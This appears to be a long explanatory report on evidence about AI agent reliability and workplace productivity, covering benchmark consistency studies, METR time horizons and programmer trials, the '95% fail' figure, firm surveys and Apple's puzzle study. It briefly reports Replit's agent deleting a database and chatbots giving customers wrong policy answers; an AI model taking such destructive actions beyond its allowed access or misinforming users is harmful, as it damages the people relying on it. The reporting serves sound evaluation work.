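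An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate. But it has no discrimination, because it reports the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails, so a manager could not use that confidence to decide which results to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

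One measure of safety is compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules. On τ-bench, the rules required the agent to verify customers' identities, charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get around company policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and serious violations were rare. A language model judged compliance, which adds some error to these results.

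Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions. An agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1 per cent would look fine on average. Replit's agent, for example, might have had an excellent record until it deleted the database.

The overall score rose only slightly over two years of new models, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. This is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring consistency. It doesn't mean that users met as many failures in 2026 as in 2024, because accuracy rose over the same period and the consistency measure can fall while an agent gets better. The evidence is also narrow, since the study used one scaffold for each benchmark and a single task on τ-bench counts for almost four percentage points.

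### Humanity's First Exam

Agents may fail because of the tools and scaffold around the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the model alone, using short questions that most people can answer. In one, the task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions in "families" of four, each made up of one original question and three close variants.

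The test covered 18 models. The five best answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. For the stricter score, a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Each of them scored 100 per cent when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to solve every question.

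The fall from 97 to 86 per cent is smaller than random mistakes would have produced. If a model had a 3 per cent chance of error on every answer, whatever the question, it would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The mistakes must therefore cluster in certain questions, which makes the weak spots easier to find in advance. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

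OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored best. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, writes that even this model fails nearly 8 per cent of the time, meaning that it gave at least one wrong answer in that share of the families. People would also occasionally make a mistake if they had to answer 16 similar questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would seem absurd to the public, and began by collecting embarrassing examples from social media. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on a random selection of easy questions. But the selection does not explain why a model that can answer a question sometimes gets it wrong.

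### The length of task an agent can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed four times in five. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a one-week horizon may finish a one-week task in a few hours.

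To estimate a horizon, METR first times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, the 80 per cent horizon would be a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon would be one ninety-ninth of it. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of ten hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 24 minutes. The value of β differs from model to model, but requiring a higher success rate always shortens the horizon.

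METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The paper also found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. METR's headline figures refer to 50 per cent success, so "can complete" here also means about half the time.

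The main criticism is that progress may not carry over to other work, because most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check and companies can train on. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this criticism. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor, one of the reliability researchers, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

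Another objection is that METR's curve treats every tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady rate of doubling may therefore not mean a steady rate of improvement. The recalculation doesn't make recent progress look smaller, because the leading models are now far past the 30-minute mark.

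*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, makes the related complaint that once METR assumes an S-shaped curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. This matters most where the test has few long tasks, and the update added more.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon measured in software is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised on tasks such as filling in an expenses form on screen.

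### Can checking and retries make up for it?

Rabanser and colleagues think that unreliability limits where agents can work alone. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion, and they think this check is why AI coding assistants are widely used despite their faults. A customer service agent's answer takes effect immediately, without such a check. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone. This matters for forecasts that agents would join the workforce.

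Others expect software checks, repeated attempts and better models to remove much of the problem. If the checks are perfect, only pass@k matters, and an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts will produce a correct result within three attempts 99.2 per cent of the time.

Real checks make mistakes, which makes retries less useful. Suppose the same agent's check accepts every good result but also one bad result in five. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts something, about 95 per cent of the accepted results will be good, compared with 80 per cent without the check. Allowing more attempts will not raise that figure, because the remaining errors are ones the check fails to catch. Programmers often have good automatic tests, but people who ask for legal advice usually do not.

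Retries would not have prevented either public failure. Replit's agent did its damage on the first attempt, so the useful remedy was to restrict its access. New York's chatbot gave ten people the same wrong answer about housing vouchers, so taking the most common of ten answers would probably have produced the same error. A check against the city's rules could have caught it.

The case for newer models is stronger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. A longer horizon also means fewer failures on shorter tasks. With β set to 1 again, a model with a 110-minute horizon would succeed on a one-hour task about 65 per cent of the time, and one with a 40-hour horizon almost 98 per cent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would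 also be perfectly consistent, but reply that models are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder.

The two sides' data overlap only partly. Rabanser and colleagues tested office-style and customer service tasks, without extra attempts to correct failures, and included no models released after mid-2026, so their results exclude GPT-6 Astra. METR's figures include that model, but they come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Kelly and colleagues also tested newer models, but on single questions without tools. Reliability may well have risen quickly in software and slowly elsewhere.

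Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these estimates with what METR's trend would predict for the same models at 80 per cent success. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR side of the comparison from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But METR's margin of error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is much too small to explain a 33-fold gap.

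## Whether the tools help at work: a trial with programmers and the "95% fail" figure

A model can complete a long task without saving anybody time, because someone still has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. METR, the non-profit behind the task-length measure, tested this with experienced programmers in 2025 and found that they took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. A month later, news sites reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Neither finding proves that AI isn't worth using at work, because METR carefully measured a narrow case, and the 95 per cent figure rests largely on interviews and a loose definition of success.

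### METR's trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. An early batch of 25 tasks used a different random method, but leaving them out did not change the result. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished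 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They usually recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

The researchers calculated the effect of AI as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from +2 to +39 per cent, so the true slowdown could be anywhere from trivial to severe. Nobody had expected a slowdown. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

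| | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |

The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and using it for months hardly changed their minds.

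The screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Some also found working with AI took less effort, which could make a task feel shorter than it was.

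The programmers' estimates of how much time AI saved them differed from the trial's measurements by 39 percentage points. That is a reason to distrust any survey that asks people to estimate this, including several described below.

### What the coin flip establishes

If programmers choose when to use AI, they may give it the easy tasks, and it will then seem to save time even if it has no effect. Flipping a coin to decide whether AI is allowed on each task prevents this, because difficult tasks, tired afternoons and awkward reviewers are then equally likely with or without AI. Any difference beyond what chance would produce must come from permission to use AI. In this trial, the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. They took 34 per cent longer in the raw data, and 19 per cent longer after the researchers adjusted for the forecasts that the programmers had made before the coin flip.

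The programmers also defined each task in advance, which mattered because they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Measuring productivity in lines of code would have shown a large gain from the same experiment.

The programmers reported their own times and knew which tasks allowed AI. But they believed AI was saving them time, so any bias in their reports would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results. The small sample is a more serious weakness, because 16 programmers may not be typical even of experts on large projects.

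Random assignment does not ensure that a result applies to people and tools outside the trial. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown was worse on tasks the programmers knew well. Someone who has spent five years on a project knows unwritten rules that are missing from the code given to a model. The researchers expected that AI might speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might reverse the result even in their own setting.

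An earlier trial fits this explanation. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Copilot made them 56 per cent faster, according to Becker and colleagues. Such servers are a common exercise, so the model had probably seen many similar ones in training, and the finished code did not have to fit into an existing project. Both trials' results can be correct for the tasks they measured. Fortune presented METR's result as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient, but a trial of 16 programmers is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

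### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become common, and more programmers were unwilling to do half their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why this made the results unreliable.

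The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

Some programmers and some tasks were missing from the data. Some of the keenest AI users refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

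Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it covers only the tasks that programmers submit. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for two of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves one hour in ten. If the programmer withholds those two tasks, even a perfectly run trial will show no time saved.

Agents also made the time spent on each task harder to measure. A programmer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, and it isn't obvious which task those minutes should count toward.

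METR thinks programmers were probably getting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that its raw figures understate the gain, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how large the change was. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the idea that the withheld tasks matter. It estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help most, and the withheld tasks were presumably of that kind.

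Programmers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but does not prove that it makes them faster, since the participants in the first trial also thought it was helping. Enthusiasts also misread these data. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes online claims that METR had now found an 18 per cent productivity boost. That figure came from ten people, and METR had warned readers not to rely on it.

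METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. It may also go back to setting everyone the same task, which would stop programmers from choosing what to submit but would lose the realism of the first trial.

Secrecy is another obstacle to measuring the effect of newer models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the information could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

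### How "no measurable impact" became "95% fail"

The 95 per cent figure comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a report that Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab issued in July 2025. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a specialised AI tool as a success if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. They looked for financial returns six months after a pilot.

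The report said its figures were only "directionally accurate", because they came from interviews instead of company accounts, and that organisations might define success differently. NANDA also had an interest in the subject, since it develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommended tools that remember and learn, as agents are supposed to.

The 5 per cent success figure applied to specialised tools that companies built or bought for a particular job. About 60 per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot, and 5 per cent had put one into successful use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. About 40 per cent of organisations reported successful use of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

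The report itself confused matters by describing the 5 per cent as a share of pilots. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) quotes the report's statement that most pilots "remain stuck with no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". On 18 August, Fortune used stronger wording in a headline that said 95 per cent of pilots were failing. In the article, Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5 per cent of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth and that most of the others had little or no measurable effect on profit. Estrada also mentioned 150 interviews, but the report had 52, and 150 is closer to its number of survey responses.

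The next day, Virtualization Review published *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). Its text is almost the same as THE Journal's, but THE Journal's headline is more careful, with "no business return" instead of "fail".

A pilot with no measured effect on profit may have lost money, produced a gain too small to notice in the accounts, produced a gain that nobody tried to measure, or needed longer than six months. The label "failing" covers all of these cases. Without a comparison group, readers also cannot tell whether AI pilots do worse than other new business software, much of which would also be unlikely to show a profit within six months.

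The count would have missed some benefits. Fortune (2025) reported the same study's finding that workers at more than 90 per cent of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, though only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions. Any time those workers saved this way would not appear as a return on the company's AI investment.

| | METR's 2025 trial | The NANDA report |
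|---|---|---|
| Sample | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | 52 organisations interviewed, 153 leaders surveyed, over 300 public projects |
| Outcome | Time to finish a task | Gains in productivity or profit, as people described them |
| Comparison | Tasks without AI, assigned at random | None |
| Best-supported conclusion | Early-2025 tools slowed these programmers on projects they knew well | Many organisations could not yet point to a financial return |

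METR's trial provides much stronger evidence for its conclusion than the NANDA report does for its own, but it provides no information about profits. The NANDA report covers the question most managers care about, but its evidence is too weak to support a numerical answer.

### More code, but not much more software

Later studies use records of what people did rather than their impressions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. It compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many of those who seemed not to use AI in the year of adoption might have been using it privately.

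Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The programmers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that people can install).

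Mert Demirer, who also worked on the Copilot trial, said in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that he had heard of programmers doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". His own data show how such speedups can have only a modest effect on what reaches users, because somebody still has to review the code, fit it in with everyone else's and decide that it is ready.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high value means that more code can make up for a shortage of reviewers, and a low value means that it mostly can't. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is low. In a simple version of their model, with the two inputs equally important, output is:

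Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

A is the amount of code and H is the human effort that has to follow it, and both start at 1. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26 per cent. To gain much more, a company would need AI that does some of the reviewing, or writes code that needs less of it.

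The researchers also looked for the new software in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store but hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. Total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

This was not a randomized trial, so programmers may have adopted an agent just as they began an ambitious project, when they would have written more code anyway. The researchers checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar paths beforehand, and tested the method by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could not observe software that companies write for their own use.

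In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 private companies using their work records, from code changes to calendars, for January 2021 to March 2026. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, partly because legal and security checks took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each company that adopted the tools with the change over the same months at companies that had not yet adopted them. This comparison works if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tools.

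After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more changes for review. The number of finished tasks rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The researchers also checked whether the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain, and found no sign that they had.

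Their records show that the time went into reviews, which took longer and drew more comments, and that more of the changes needed revision. In METR's trial, the programmer who prompted the AI also checked its output, but in a company colleagues do much of the checking. A programmer there can truthfully report working faster while the team finishes about as much as before.

### What companies have gained so far

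The best survey of company results is also the one whose findings seem closest to the NANDA report's. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through central banks that had recruited broad samples of firms. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years.

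That supports the modest version of the 95 per cent claim, that most firms had not yet seen a gain. It does not show that nine in ten AI projects had failed, since some of these firms had not adopted AI and others used it lightly. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or 2.25 per cent in the United States. Economists would welcome such a gain after a long period of weak growth, but it is far smaller than AI companies have promised.

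Executives may overestimate their gains from AI, just as programmers do. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other executives in the same winter. The executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent on average in 2025. But their answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment implied smaller gains, of about 0.8 per cent in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

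Baslandze and colleagues think delay is the most likely explanation, because a better product takes time to bring in money. They compare the situation to the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a decade before productivity growth picked up. Delay is plausible, but METR's trial suggests another explanation, that some of the perceived gain isn't real. Revenue figures from the next few years should help to distinguish between the two explanations.

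Workers can also save time without producing more. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of South Korean workers and found that 51.8 per cent used generative AI for work. It cut working time by 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, and the researchers conclude that most of the saving went into leisure during the working day. This benefits workers but will not show up in company accounts. The savings are self-reported, so they may be too high.

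Many firms are still working out what to use AI for. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of administrative records from the business version of ChatGPT, warns against treating rapid adoption as evidence of a productivity gain. The records show who uses the product and for what, but not the firm's output.

*Mapping AI into Production* reports a field experiment on whether finding the right uses for AI helps firms. Researchers showed some of the 515 fast-growing startups in the experiment how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44 per cent more uses for it than the control group, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 per cent lower.

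This is the strongest evidence here that AI can improve a company's results, and it does not depend on a better model, because the control firms could use AI too. Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a few firms may account for much of the average, and a typical startup probably gained far less. Reading about how successful companies reorganise might also help a young firm in ways unrelated to AI. A startup can change how it works in a few weeks, but a bank with thousands of employees and decades-old software would find the same advice much harder to follow.

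## Apple's puzzle study and the claim that models cannot reason

Puzzles make it easier to see why an AI tool fails than workplace studies do, because fewer other things affect the result. In June 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that these models solved small versions of four puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. Within days, people were citing the study as proof that AI does not reason. The failures were mostly real, but some of the puzzles had no solution, and the study did not provide enough evidence for such a broad claim.

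### Four puzzles that can grow

The researchers wanted problems that a model could not have memorised. They had compared models on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse, possibly because they had seen the older problems in training. With a puzzle, the researchers could keep the rules the same and raise the difficulty by adding pieces.

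- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the single gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
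- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly compared models with and without the long working, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. They analysed 25 answers at each puzzle size, allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, and did not let any model write and run code. A program then checked each answer by replaying its list of moves. A solution didn't have to be the shortest possible, but one illegal move made it a failure.

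Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and extra attempts did not help.

Two other results surprised the researchers. The reasoning models wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but wrote less as they neared the point of failure, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They also did no better when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. The paper concludes that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledges that puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning.

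### From four puzzles to all reasoning

The public version of the claim was much broader. *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* quotes and criticises a post on X, with 12 million views, which said that Apple had "just proved" that such models "don't actually reason at all". VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* reports that many people on X treated the paper as an admission that language models are glorified autocomplete. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* said that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini had been "stumped by even the simplest of puzzles". Apple had tested neither model, and the models it did test could solve the simplest puzzles.

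Gary Marcus made the most influential version of the claim. In a *Guardian* column, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he wrote that the paper showed the new models had been "wildly oversold". In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he argued that a system unable to solve a puzzle that a computer program solved in 1957 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence. He also quoted a message from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, who said the models' process "is not logical and intelligent" because they failed even when given the procedure for solving the puzzle. Mirzadeh added that he was not arguing that models have limits and people don't.

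Others thought the result was less remarkable. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that it looked like a more thorough version of the many trick questions that had already exposed faults in language models.

### How long an answer has to be

The most popular objection was that the models had run out of room. To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then:

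M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. A move takes about ten tokens in the format Apple asked for.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

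No model could have listed a full solution for 13 disks within the limit, however well it understood the puzzle. A score of zero on puzzles that large is therefore not evidence about a model's ability to reason. Apple removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of the paper.

The output limit explains the zeros for the tallest towers, but it does not explain why accuracy had already collapsed at seven or eight disks, when a complete answer needs about 4 per cent of the limit. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after only about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks after about 100 of the 1,023. A later paper, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models only 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and none of their answers was cut off.

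### Stopping early, and puzzles with no solution

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply to Apple. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. An early version estimated that models would run out of tokens at six or seven disks, because it assumed that they wrote out a complete list of moves at every step of their working. Readers pointed out that the models did not do this, and Lawsen corrected the estimate to 12 or 13 disks. He accepts that the collapse came well before that.

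He now argues that the models chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Apple's scoring counted such an answer as a failure, so it could not distinguish a model that was unable to continue from one that stopped early. This criticism of the scoring is fair, but stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move at step 40.

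Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. The models evidently knew the method, but they may have remembered it from one of the many published versions, which is a reason Apple's researchers gave for not allowing code. A more informative test would change the puzzle's rules so that no published program solves it, and then ask the models to write a program that does.

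The objection about River Crossing is much stronger. Apple gave the models a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and marked them as failing with six or more pairs, when the puzzle can't be solved with that boat. Apple dropped these cases from its revised paper, explaining that larger groups need a four-seat boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. It added that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings.

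Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council retested both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles and gave the model ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-seat boat, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat.

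The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, rowing back for the next. Nobody is separated from their agent, so repeating these two moves gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Getting five pairs across in a three-seat boat requires real planning. The 100-pair result is still evidence against the claim that models cannot keep track of a long sequence of moves.

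The Tower of Hanoi results support Apple's study. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

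### Planning and execution

If the models knew the method and had room to write out the answer, why did they fail? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that they had the right plan and slipped while carrying it out. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, the number of steps H that it can complete with probability s is:

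H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Small improvements in accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and telling them which words' numbers to add to a running total, so that no planning was needed. Even models that made almost no mistakes on the first step became less accurate in later ones. In one experiment where models answered without written working, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With written working, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

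*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) applies a similar idea to the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers labelled ten disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and asked models for the first part of the solution. Accuracy fell in the way they expected from a build-up of small random errors.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate, adding a disk would roughly square the chance of a perfect answer. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at less than 80 per cent with seven disks and almost zero with eight. If accuracy with seven was close to 80 per cent, it should have been about 64 per cent with eight. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, although the rules and the method were the same.

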